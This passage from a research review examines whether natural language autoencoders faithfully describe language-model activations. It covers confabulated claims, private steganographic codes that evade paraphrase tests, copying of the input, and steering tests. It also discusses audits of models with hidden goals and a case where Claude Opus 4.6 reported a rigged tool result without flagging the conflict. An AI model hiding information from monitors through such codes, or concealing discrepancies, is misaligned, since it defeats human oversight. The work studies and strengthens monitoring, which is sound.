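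This helps explain the 0.68. An explanation can get most of its score by describing the last word correctly and giving a roughly suitable subject, even if the rest is false. Wrong details about the right subject may not lower the score, but a paragraph about the wrong subject does. In the Gemma experiment, replacing paragraphs with ones from a random explanation consistently gave lower scores than deleting them.

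### Does training add false claims?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable claims from explanations by the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA and compare them with the text. They then deleted the claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. The difference between true and false claims gave some reason to expect that training on reconstruction would reduce false claims.

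The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. One reason may be that the difference between true and false claims was reliable on average but noisy for individual texts, so the reconstructor gave the verbalizer only a weak signal about which claims to drop.

Lek and colleagues (September 2026) found that an index of confabulation rose with FVE in their three NLAs, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. They had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash divide the NLAs' explanations into claims and label each one as supported by the text, contradicted by it or unsupported.

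Those correlations sound stronger than they are. Two quantities that both rise over a training run will be highly correlated whether or not one causes the other. The index also has two components:

index = ½ × (share of bad claims now / share at the start) + ½ × (writing defects now / writing defects at the start)

where a bad claim is one that the text contradicts or doesn't support. The share of bad claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%, which is an increase of less than a fifth. Writing defects, such as unclear or contradictory sentences, increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation and roughly doubled or more. Most of the rise in the index therefore came from bad writing, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw get worse.

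The actual disagreement is between no clear change in false claims and an increase of up to 11 points. Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA is on the pessimistic side, with an increase of about 13 points. The three studies differ in almost everything that could matter:

| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Zhang and Turner | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under study | Claude models | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B |
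| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 in the detailed analysis | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Scoring of claims | Whether the text supports each checkable claim | From 0 to 1, with generous partial credit | Supported, contradicted or unsupported |
| False claims during training | Roughly flat | 79% to 92% | Up by at most 11 points |

The most obvious reason is that the Claude models are much more capable, and so are the verbalizers, which start as copies of them. Their explanations are also longer, at about 500 tokens instead of 150, which leaves room for general statements that are easier to get right. The judges could also account for some of the difference. Claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts are common, and a small change in how a judge treats them could easily move the result by 10 points. Running one judge on all the NLAs would help settle this, but outsiders can't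 do that for Claude because Anthropic released NLAs only for open models.

Lek and colleagues' judge rated between 76% and 93% of claims from the released NLAs as unsupported or contradicted. In one example from a Qwen NLA, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicates that the sentence is about someone's real name, but the names it contains are Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

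Explanations like this can be informative. In Lek and colleagues' test with pairs of closely related texts, the averages imply that a judge with the right explanation typically gave the right answer a probability of about 60 to 67% after the warm start and 68 to 82% later in training. So training can make explanations more useful for answering questions and also make more of their claims false. Readers may be able to rely on an explanation for its general subject, but probably not for specific names.

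### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues suspect that the squared error is part of the problem, because it gives no reward for an explanation like "east or west" in their example with four directions. Their remedy is to give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), which is east, and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), from noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate. Without an explanation, the noisy copy is almost equally close to east and north. The best guess is an average of all four directions, weighted by how likely each makes the noisy copy. This is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "east or west" is now rewarded because it excludes north, which changes the best guess to (0.91, 0) and reduces the squared error to 0.008.

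Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues built on this idea, trains the reconstructor to work out the noise at many different noise levels. The verbalizer's reward is

−½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ, for λ from −8 to 8

where ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise. The intermediate levels matter most. With almost no noise, the copy reveals the activation whatever the explanation is, and with nothing but noise, the method reduces to ordinary reconstruction. In the example with four directions, "east or west" improves the reward by about log 2, which is exactly the value of halving the number of possibilities.

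The results improved on all three models, comparing the best late checkpoint of each run:

| Model | Bad claims, ordinary NLA | Bad claims, Flow-NLA | Text classification, ordinary NLA | Text classification, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Writing defects also fell, by roughly a third to a half. However, explanations from the Apertus version became less useful for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Their score fell from 73.6 to 69.6.

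It isn't clear why false claims became less common. The argument about averages explains why Flow-NLA rewards more kinds of information, but a false phrase that helps to identify the activation still earns a reward. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the drop to the new reward alone. For instance, Flow-NLA scores explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors, which may make training steadier. Most of the claims in Flow-NLA's explanations are still unsupported or contradicted. Other work trains more directly for truth, as Bazzani and Mossing did in their final phase, and *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* also reports an improvement from changing the reward.

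In Flow-NLA, the decoder receives a noisy copy of the original as well as the surrogate, so the reward isn't a round-trip score. For a proper round trip, the tester must start the decoder from pure noise. The decoder then produces a different vector on each run, all supposedly compatible with the explanation, so the tester should report results for several samples.

### Picking the true explanation out of a line-up

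A claim-flip audit measures how far the score moves. A simpler test is whether the true version of a claim scores higher than a false one. In October 2026, Denamganaï tested this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from real chat conversations. Each line-up contained the NLA's explanation of an activation and up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor turned each explanation into a vector, and the explanation whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the activation won.

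The right explanation won all 320 comparisons, across 40 conversations, when the alternatives were explanations of other conversations. Another language model then wrote closer alternatives by changing one claim in the original and keeping the grammar, length and structure. In one conversation, it changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of the time against these alternatives. With a small sample (n = 35), the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance. Alternatives with two or four changed claims were about as hard to reject.

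The geometry explains why the differences are so slight. The reconstruction already misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, as one would expect of an unrelated change in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Treating the angles as the sides of a right-angled triangle, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

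The one-claim rivals did in fact increase the error by 0.06 degrees on average. Another conversation's explanation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

Unfamiliar wording from an outside model is unlikely to explain the result. Denamganaï tested this by having the same outside model paraphrase explanations without changing their meaning. The typical paraphrase increased the reconstruction error only 2.1% as much as switching to another activation's explanation did, although 5% of paraphrases increased it more than a quarter as much. The false rivals also kept at least 96% of the original words. Light paraphrases increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, far more than the false rivals did, even though the paraphrases preserved the meaning.

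There is a serious problem with the 60.2%, however. The experiment assumes that the NLA's own explanation is true. Lek and colleagues' judge found that 92.6% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA were unsupported or contradicted, so many of the rivals probably replaced one false claim with another, and there was no right answer to prefer. Suppose that a share p of the changed claims were true to begin with, and that the reconstructor always preferred a true claim and guessed otherwise. The original would then win

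p + ½(1 − p) = ½ + ½p

of the comparisons. This equals 60.2% when p is about 0.2. A perfect judge of truth would therefore get the same result as the one Denamganaï observed if a fifth of the claims were true. Dingeto's audit makes such a perfect judge very unlikely, but the line-up can't rule it out. A better version would first check each claim against the text, then replace true claims with false ones and false claims with true ones, and report the two separately.

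### Reporting claims

A write-up should give the share of claims that are true and the share that are grounded, but neither figure shows whether grounded claims are more often true. For that, readers need the four combinations. Here are some invented results for 200 claims:

| | True of the text | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 6 | 3 |
| Not grounded | 44 | 147 |

A quarter of these claims are true and 4.5% are grounded. Two thirds of the grounded claims are true, compared with 23% of the others. Grounding therefore seems useful as a filter, though it keeps only nine claims and discards 44 of the 50 true ones. Nine claims are also too few to reliably estimate the share of grounded claims that are true. When calculating the uncertainty, the tester should resample whole explanations instead of single claims, because claims in the same explanation tend to be right or wrong together.

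The write-up should also state which model judged the claims, how it treated unsupported ones, the grounding threshold and the share of valid edits, since the results depend on these. It helps to run the same test on a few claims known to be in the activation, as Dingeto did with topics, because a low grounded share means little if the test misses most of these too. Anyone without a careful editor can mask the words of each claim with neutral filler and rescore the explanation. In Dingeto's comparison, masking agreed almost perfectly with the flips (an AUC of 0.997).

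Results for general and specific claims should be reported separately. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, the explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes and trusting a specific claim more when it recurs across tokens. They tested whether recurring claims are more reliable by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The ten explanations are not independent, though, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and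 the verbalizer may make the same mistake at each of them.

A true claim may also fail to recur, because the state it describes may be brief. In one of Anthropic's audits, a tool was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy at that moment and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A strict rule requiring claims to recur would have discarded the claim about deception. They also couldn't check that claim against the text, as they could with the Korean chronicle, because it was about the model's own processing. The error rates above don't cover such claims, since they were all measured on claims about the input.

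## Private codes, copied inputs and the reader's own knowledge

In the lease example, the reconstructor depended on the word "deposit" although the text was about rent. This may be because training the verbalizer and the reconstructor together had given the word a meaning other than its ordinary one. Image researchers ran into this problem years before anyone trained an NLA.

### A map with a photograph hidden in it

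Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of networks that translate between two kinds of image. One network, F, turned aerial photographs into maps, and the other, G, turned maps into aerial photographs. They trained on about 1,000 images of each kind, with no photograph matched to its own map. F's output had to look like a real map, G's had to look like a real photograph, and a round trip had to return the original image. The loss for the round trip was

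‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

for a photograph x and a map y.

The reconstructed photographs were suspiciously accurate. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots, and G reproduced every dot even though the map showed that area as solid grey. When the researchers increased the contrast of the maps, faint variation appeared in areas that had looked plain. Adding noise of only about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to see, disrupted G's output almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did little harm, so most of the information about the photograph must have been in the fine-grained variation.

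Training favored an F that hid detail, because many photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map isn't enough to identify the photograph it came from. G adapted as well. The researchers could make it produce any photograph they chose by slightly altering an unrelated map, and the alteration needed became smaller as training went on.

NLAs and Chalnev's *cycle consistent activation oracles* are trained on the same kind of loop. An English paragraph can also contain a hidden signal in many ways, for example in the order of its points or the choice between synonyms.

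### What a paraphrase test can find

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code in the explanations from their Claude NLAs by rewriting the explanations and measuring the FVE again. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. If the exact wording had carried much of the information, the French translation should have lowered the FVE much more.

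Removing contradictory claims did lower the FVE substantially, as did compressing the explanation to two or three sentences, and these drops may have grown late in training. Both rewrites delete content, so the FVE should fall even if there is no private code.

Dingeto found much the same with the released Qwen NLA. Its explanations kept 89% of their score after a paraphrase and 83% after synonym substitution, but only 37% after their words were shuffled. The reconstructor seems to use the meaning of whole sentences. Denamganaï's paraphrases of the same NLA's explanations also usually lowered the score only slightly.

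The reconstruction objective by itself does nothing to prevent a private code, as the garbled output of the early runs without a warm start showed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce one even after a warm start, although they haven't seen it happen.

A paraphrase test also misses any code that depends on the meaning of words. For example, the verbalizer might write "market" whenever a story takes place in a forest, and the reconstructor might learn to turn "market" into the activation for a forest. A paraphrase might change the word to "bazaar", and a French translation would use "marché". Because the reconstructor is a language model that represents these words similarly, it would probably still produce the forest activation. The score would hardly change, even though the explanation would still name the wrong place.

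The reconstruction loss can't rule this out. If a story can take place in 12 locations, there are 12! = 479,001,600 ways to assign the 12 names to them, one each. A reconstructor scores equally well with any of these assignments once it has learned which one is in use. Only one assignment is correct, and about 176 million get every location wrong.

### Codes in synthetic stories

Dingeto showed that codes of this kind do develop in training. Dingeto trained small transformers from scratch on 120,000 stories, each made by filling a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending from short lists. The NLA read an activation taken after the name, place and object had appeared, but before the activity and ending. Dingeto therefore knew whether each claim was true and whether the activation could contain the answer.

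In a typical example, the explanation scored 0.94 on the rescaled cosine:

| | In the story | In the explanation | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The only true claim barely affects the score, while three of the false ones clearly do. The word "paint" is the oddest case, because the model had not reached the activity yet. The verbalizer named one anyway because it had learned to fill every slot in the template. A free choice among eight activities can carry up to three bits of information about something else.

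Codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, across two kinds of story. In the affected slots, the share of claims that were grounded was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true.

To test whether the words had a private meaning, Dingeto scored the same explanations with an independent reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. The share of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The true claims stayed grounded, whereas a reconstructor that was simply worse would have lost them too. Dingeto then trained another independent reconstructor on descriptions that kept the slot words but changed the sentence patterns and order. Its results were within about 0.05 of the first one's, so the particular template is unlikely to explain the drop.

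This is compatible with what Anthropic found. The tests on Claude's NLAs make it unlikely that much information depends on exact wording, but Dingeto's codes use ordinary words with the wrong meaning, and most paraphrases would preserve such codes. The setting also matters, because the synthetic NLA was small and had to make a claim for every slot, even those it had no information about. A verbalizer that writes freely about real text can leave out details it has no information about, though the many invented names in NLA explanations suggest that it often doesn't.

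Dingeto made the swap only on synthetic stories, so it remains unclear how many of the grounded false claims in an ordinary NLA are codes. One could run the test on an ordinary NLA by training a new reconstructor on the warm-start summaries, which the verbalizer didn't write. This reconstructor would probably score lower on everything because it is unused to the verbalizer's style, so an overall drop would be weak evidence of codes. A better sign of a code is a false claim that stops being grounded while true claims in the same explanations stay grounded. If someone has already trained two NLAs on the same model, they could pair the verbalizer of one with the reconstructor of the other instead of training a new reconstructor, but two runs with the same warm start may share some conventions.

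More generally, once someone optimizes explanations against a reconstruction score, a high score is no longer evidence that they are true.

### Changing the model instead of the explanation

Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In this method, RECAP, simple linear classifiers read one of the model's layers during training and predict the chosen facts. The model then minimizes

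language-modelling loss + w × classifiers' loss

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. With the synthetic stories, this raised the language-modelling loss by only 0.001. NLAs trained afterwards on these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. In one further test, Dingeto chose only some of the facts and expected codes to appear in the remaining slots. None did, and the reason is unknown.

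The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text. Here the chosen facts were mainly whether each of 64 common words had occurred recently. New probes detected these words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The rise in loss, about 0.01, was too small to distinguish from zero. But only 44% of the recent words that the NLA named had occurred, up from 6% without RECAP. Because 78% of the named words were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, the reconstruction still depended on many false ones. The probe is therefore a more reliable way than the NLA to find out which of these 64 words occurred recently.

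The facts also have to be chosen carefully. With 512 words instead of 64, the first classifiers reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and the words became no easier to read. Weighting the rare positive cases more heavily fixed this, but the language-modelling loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20.

RECAP's benefits also faded when Dingeto continued training without the classifiers. Most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps, although using the classifiers at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP didn't help with words outside the chosen set. Replacing the activation at the chosen layer hardly changed the model's behaviour, so RECAP doesn't show that the model uses what it stores. RECAP also changes the model it is applied to, so an auditor can't use it to explain an existing model.

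### Explanations that quote the input

A verbalizer can also pass on information openly, by repeating the text the model has just read. Every quoted word is accurate and has its usual meaning, so neither a fact check nor an independent reconstructor would reveal a problem. The reconstructor began as a copy of the model's earlier layers, so given the original text, it could in principle compute the activation much as the model did. The score would be excellent, but the explanation would contain only what a person could already get from the input.

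NLA explanations sometimes quote whole sentences, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons why they don't consist mostly of copied text. First, an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations came from longer texts, so a complete copy wouldn't fit. Second, they suggest that with so little space, describing the model's processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does. They warn that stronger optimization could still lead to copying.

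The limit on length only partly guards against copying, because the most recent words matter so much. Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.64 from the last 12 tokens alone, and quoting those takes up little of an explanation. They also trained an NLA whose verbalizer received the activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one. This made the recent words easy to recover, and its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Its FVE was about 0.8. The explanations were still about as useful as the ordinary version's on most of the evaluations, and better for dating old books, so quotation doesn't necessarily displace other information.

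Dingeto gave the source text to the released Qwen NLA's own reconstructor. The source text scored 0.27 and a paraphrase of it scored 0.24, compared with 0.84 for the NLA's explanations. But this reconstructor was trained only on explanations and may handle other kinds of text badly, so the gap may not mean that the explanations contain far more information about the activation than the source text does.

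Dingeto attributes only a minor part of the gap to this. Bazzani and Mossing's baseline suggests that it could be most of it, because their reconstructor did train on source text. For least-squares predictions, the cosine after subtracting the mean is roughly the square root of the FVE:

√0.64 = 0.8

Dingeto's score also subtracts the mean, so the two figures are roughly comparable, although they come from different models and layers. The cosine of 0.8 from 12 tokens of source text is much closer to the explanations' 0.84 than to 0.27.

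The fair input-only baseline is a reconstructor trained on source text, with as many tokens as the explanations have. To test a single explanation, the tester can delete every run of, say, four or more tokens that also occurs in the source, score what is left, and compare that with the score after deleting the same number of other tokens. If deleting the copied runs lowers the score much more, the explanation's score depended on the copied text.

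Activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely, have a similar problem. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained them partly to predict the tokens just before or after a given position, then tested them on questions whose answers were absent from the input text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle works out the nearby text from the activation and paraphrases it, and that other answers were too vague to be wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* designed training questions that an oracle can't answer through text inversion, which made answers modestly less vague and reduced hallucinations.

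### Whose knowledge is it?

An explanation that includes information missing from the text may still reveal nothing about the model under study. If a describing model can infer from an activation that the text mentions the United States, it can add from its own knowledge that the currency is the dollar, a fact the model under study may not have learned.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods that are older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a prompt and lets an untrained describing model continue. LIT trains the describing model to answer questions and gives it the activations from every position. The questions came from six categories used in earlier work, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the describing model the original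 text and the question, without any activations. The average accuracies were:

| What the describing model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations from every position (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the text on average. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions using this imperfect copy. Its average was again 0.64. So a good score on these questions shows that the activations preserve the input, but it isn't evidence that the method reads anything else from them.

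These questions ask for common knowledge, which both models may have. The researchers therefore invented people with six attributes each, including a country and a favourite food, and trained only the target model on their biographies. They made three versions of the biographies. They matched the attributes to stereotypes associated with the names in the first, shuffled the attributes among the people in the second, and made up both the names and the attributes in the third.

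LIT named the right country for 72% of the people in the first version, 3% in the second and none in the third. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes in the third version, even though the target model had learned them. With the shuffled data, the describing model's answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned, so its answers were apparently guesses based on the names.

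The zeros don't prove that the methods ignored information in the activations, because that information may not have been there in a readable form. In a later version with more people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25. After the describing model had also learned the invented facts, LIT averaged 0.24.

Li and colleagues then kept this describing model but replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the facts. A method that relied only on the target's activations should have failed, but LIT averaged 0.27. Guessing among so few possible answers must account for part of these scores. Even so, training the target on the facts gave no advantage.

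NLAs differ from both methods because they include a round trip. If the verbalizer adds "dollar" when the activation has nothing to do with dollars, the reconstruction should get worse, but the claim-flip audit suggests that this penalty is often tiny. The reconstructor also has its own knowledge. Given "the capital of France", it may produce an activation that represents Paris, so an explanation can score well even if it leaves out the fact that mattered.

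The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model under study, so its own knowledge is especially hard to separate from what it gets from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on fabricated documents about an Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The explanations sometimes named the study even for a general prompt such as "What is your hidden goal?", although none of the NLA's own training data mentioned it. But the verbalizer's starting weights contained this knowledge, so it could have produced the name without finding it in the activation.

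Some evidence counts against that explanation. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and earlier work had also failed to find the general concept there. If the name came only from the verbalizer's weights, the layer should have made little difference. A more direct control would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents. If the verbalizer still named the Oxford study as often, the name would not be evidence about the activation.

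### When the explanation beats the text

Bazzani and Mossing give the best reply to Li and colleagues. They looked for attributes of a text that Qwen3-8B seems to pick up but can't report well when asked. They used 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 book excerpts from three periods, and 849 English essays by people with nine native languages, after removing documents that gave the answer away. They asked Qwen for each attribute in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or NLA explanations from 4 to 8 positions in the text. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations than with the text.

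This kind of input-only baseline matched the older methods, but it lost here. The verbalizer started as a copy of Qwen, so it couldn't draw on a larger model's general knowledge. Copying the input wouldn't explain the result either, because Qwen did worse when it had the whole text.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a capable enough reader could use. The result supports the claim that NLAs can bring out knowledge that Qwen has but doesn't use when asked. This is a weaker claim than saying that NLAs find something the text can't reveal.

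The warm start may also have helped, since the verbalizer could have learned from Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries to mention things like a book's period. A stricter baseline would train Qwen to write the same kind of summary directly from the text, without activations, and then have it answer from those summaries. If the NLA explanations still did better, neither Sonnet's example nor the extra step of writing a description could account for the difference.

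Models fine-tuned to hide a word allow a test in which neither the text nor the verbalizer contains the answer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve such models, each trained to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without using the word. The verbalizers were trained only on the original models, so they couldn't have learned which word each fine-tuned model was hiding. Their explanations named the hidden word at 14 to 27% of positions.

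A good guesser might still work out the word from the hints. To rule this out, a tester can run the same text through models with different secrets. A verbalizer that only recovered the input would give the same answer for every model.

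## Does the explanation predict what an intervention does?

A verbalizer can correctly name a hidden word without revealing anything about how the model uses it. Šekrst and Geld based their October 2026 argument against NLAs on this distinction. They divide an explanation into an identifying part, which picks out the activation, and a characterizing part, which describes what the activation does to produce the output. They argue that reconstruction tests only the identifying part.

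Their example is an explanation with two clauses: the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the vector. If so, deleting the second clause leaves the score unchanged, and replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class may do so too. If the second clause moves the rebuilt vector, the score depends on where the vector goes, not on whether the clause is true.

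For the same reason, the round-trip test did not penalize the invented "Mr Shaw" in the lease example, but anyone can check a landlord's name against the lease. No text can settle what the model is deciding, but an intervention might. If the state softens bad news, removing it should make the model blunter. If the state estimates social class, removing it should change how the model addresses different readers.

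### The Dallas experiment

Šekrst and Geld take their standard from an experiment by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, first identifying Texas and then its capital, or it could have memorized the answer. Circuit tracing suggested that groups of features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital" were involved, and the researchers settled on these labels before they intervened.

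Each label implied a different result. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group, hardly affected "say a capital", and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

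A reconstruction score could not have replaced the intervention test. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that recovers only what the two phrases share, so it would give both the same score.

The experiment is a demanding but imperfect test. The features belong to a transcoder, not to the model itself. The technique also fixes some of the effects between features in advance, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. They found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, and circuit tracing gave them satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most neuron labels failed a similar test in Huang and colleagues' intervention mode.

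### What a defender of NLAs could accept

A defender can accept most of the argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves point out that their objective doesn't require an explanation to have any semantic relation to the activation, and they back up each of their case studies with another method. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reported nearly normal reconstruction from an NLA even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible, so it is hard to maintain that a good reconstruction score guarantees a faithful explanation.

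The division into two parts is easier to dispute. The warm-start summaries list what a model would use to predict the next words, so NLA explanations often identify a state by what the model is about to do. For example, "The next line will rhyme on 'rabbit'" both identifies the state and predicts the output, and anyone can compare that prediction with what the model then writes.

Vitenko made a comparison of this kind on 289 correct solutions by a small Qwen reasoning model. The word "Wait" appeared in 43.6% of the explanations just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", compared with 1.7% before an ordinary paragraph. Because the verbalizer received only the activation, the explanations carry information about what the model will do next, but they may not describe why. The activation might encode only that an answer has appeared, and the verbalizer might add "Wait" because reasoning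 models tend to write it after an answer. Consistent with this, 61.6% of the explanations before "Wait" contained the word "answer", compared with 22.5% before an ordinary paragraph.

Šekrst and Geld also draw on the experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims. Deleting unrelated false claims affected the reconstruction less than deleting related ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score tracks proximity instead of truth. A defender of the score could answer that a measure of approximate truth should behave this way, since naming the wrong Korean chronicle is a smaller mistake than describing a football match. But all the deleted claims were about the text, so this answer doesn't help with claims about the model's processing.

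Šekrst and Geld's most pessimistic argument is that auditors lack independent checks in the cases where they need them. Researchers know the hidden goal of a model they trained to have one, but nobody knows whether a production model has a hidden goal. This argument seems too strong, because an intervention can test an explanation that predicts behaviour even when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Šekrst and Geld go on to propose such a test themselves. Their argument is stronger for a claim such as "the model believes it is being tested", which doesn't clearly predict a particular behaviour.

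### Editing a claim and steering with the difference

The test uses the reconstructor to turn an edit of the text into a change in the model. The tester takes an explanation z, changes one claim to get z′, and rebuilds both:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

If Δ is close to zero, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and Šekrst and Geld would mark it as unverified. Otherwise the tester adds the difference to the original activation h at the same position and layer, and lets the model continue:

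h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength, so at 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation. The tester should write down the expected change in behaviour before running the model, then sample many continuations at several strengths. In an invented example, the explanation of an activation in a lease predicts that a date comes next, and the tester changes "date" to "amount of money". The model should then write "$800" more often and "the first of the month" less often.

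The formula can greatly magnify an edit. Suppose changing one word turns the rebuilt vector by 1.6 degrees, a shift of about 2.8% of its length. Steering with that edit at a strength of 0.5 would amplify the shift about 18 times, so the model might respond to a much larger change than the one in the text. A write-up should give the length of Δ before rescaling.

Any large intervention can disturb a model, so the test needs a random direction for comparison. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) draws one uniformly and scales it to the same length as the real intervention. A uniform direction is a lenient comparison, as it is for splicing errors. Editing an unrelated claim in the same explanation would give a fairer one.

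As another important control, the tester can write two plain sentences, "a date comes next" and "an amount of money comes next", and steer the model with the difference between their reconstructions. If this works equally well, the experiment has shown that the reconstructor turns English into effective steering vectors, but not that the verbalizer's explanation fitted the activation.

Steering also tests the new claim more directly than the old one. Making a model write "$800" doesn't show that it had been relying on a representation of a date. *Steering the Language Axis* handles this by removing a direction as well as adding to it:

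h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

where d is the direction, with length one, and μ is an average activation. If the model stops writing dates after this, but not after the removal of a random direction, the original state probably mattered.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the steering procedure on the couplet about the carrot. They changed everything connected with the rhyme in the explanation at the line break, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then added the difference to Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break only.

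At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the second line. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%, and some successes were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also tried direct patching, which replaces the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, scaled to the activation's original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

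Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be reproduced imperfectly by the reconstructor. A poor reconstruction would explain why "mouse" didn't appear, but it explains less well why Opus kept the old rhyme even when the whole vector was removed. Opus could probably still work out the rhyme from other layers or from the first line. If so, the explanation may have described a real plan that the model didn't need at that point.

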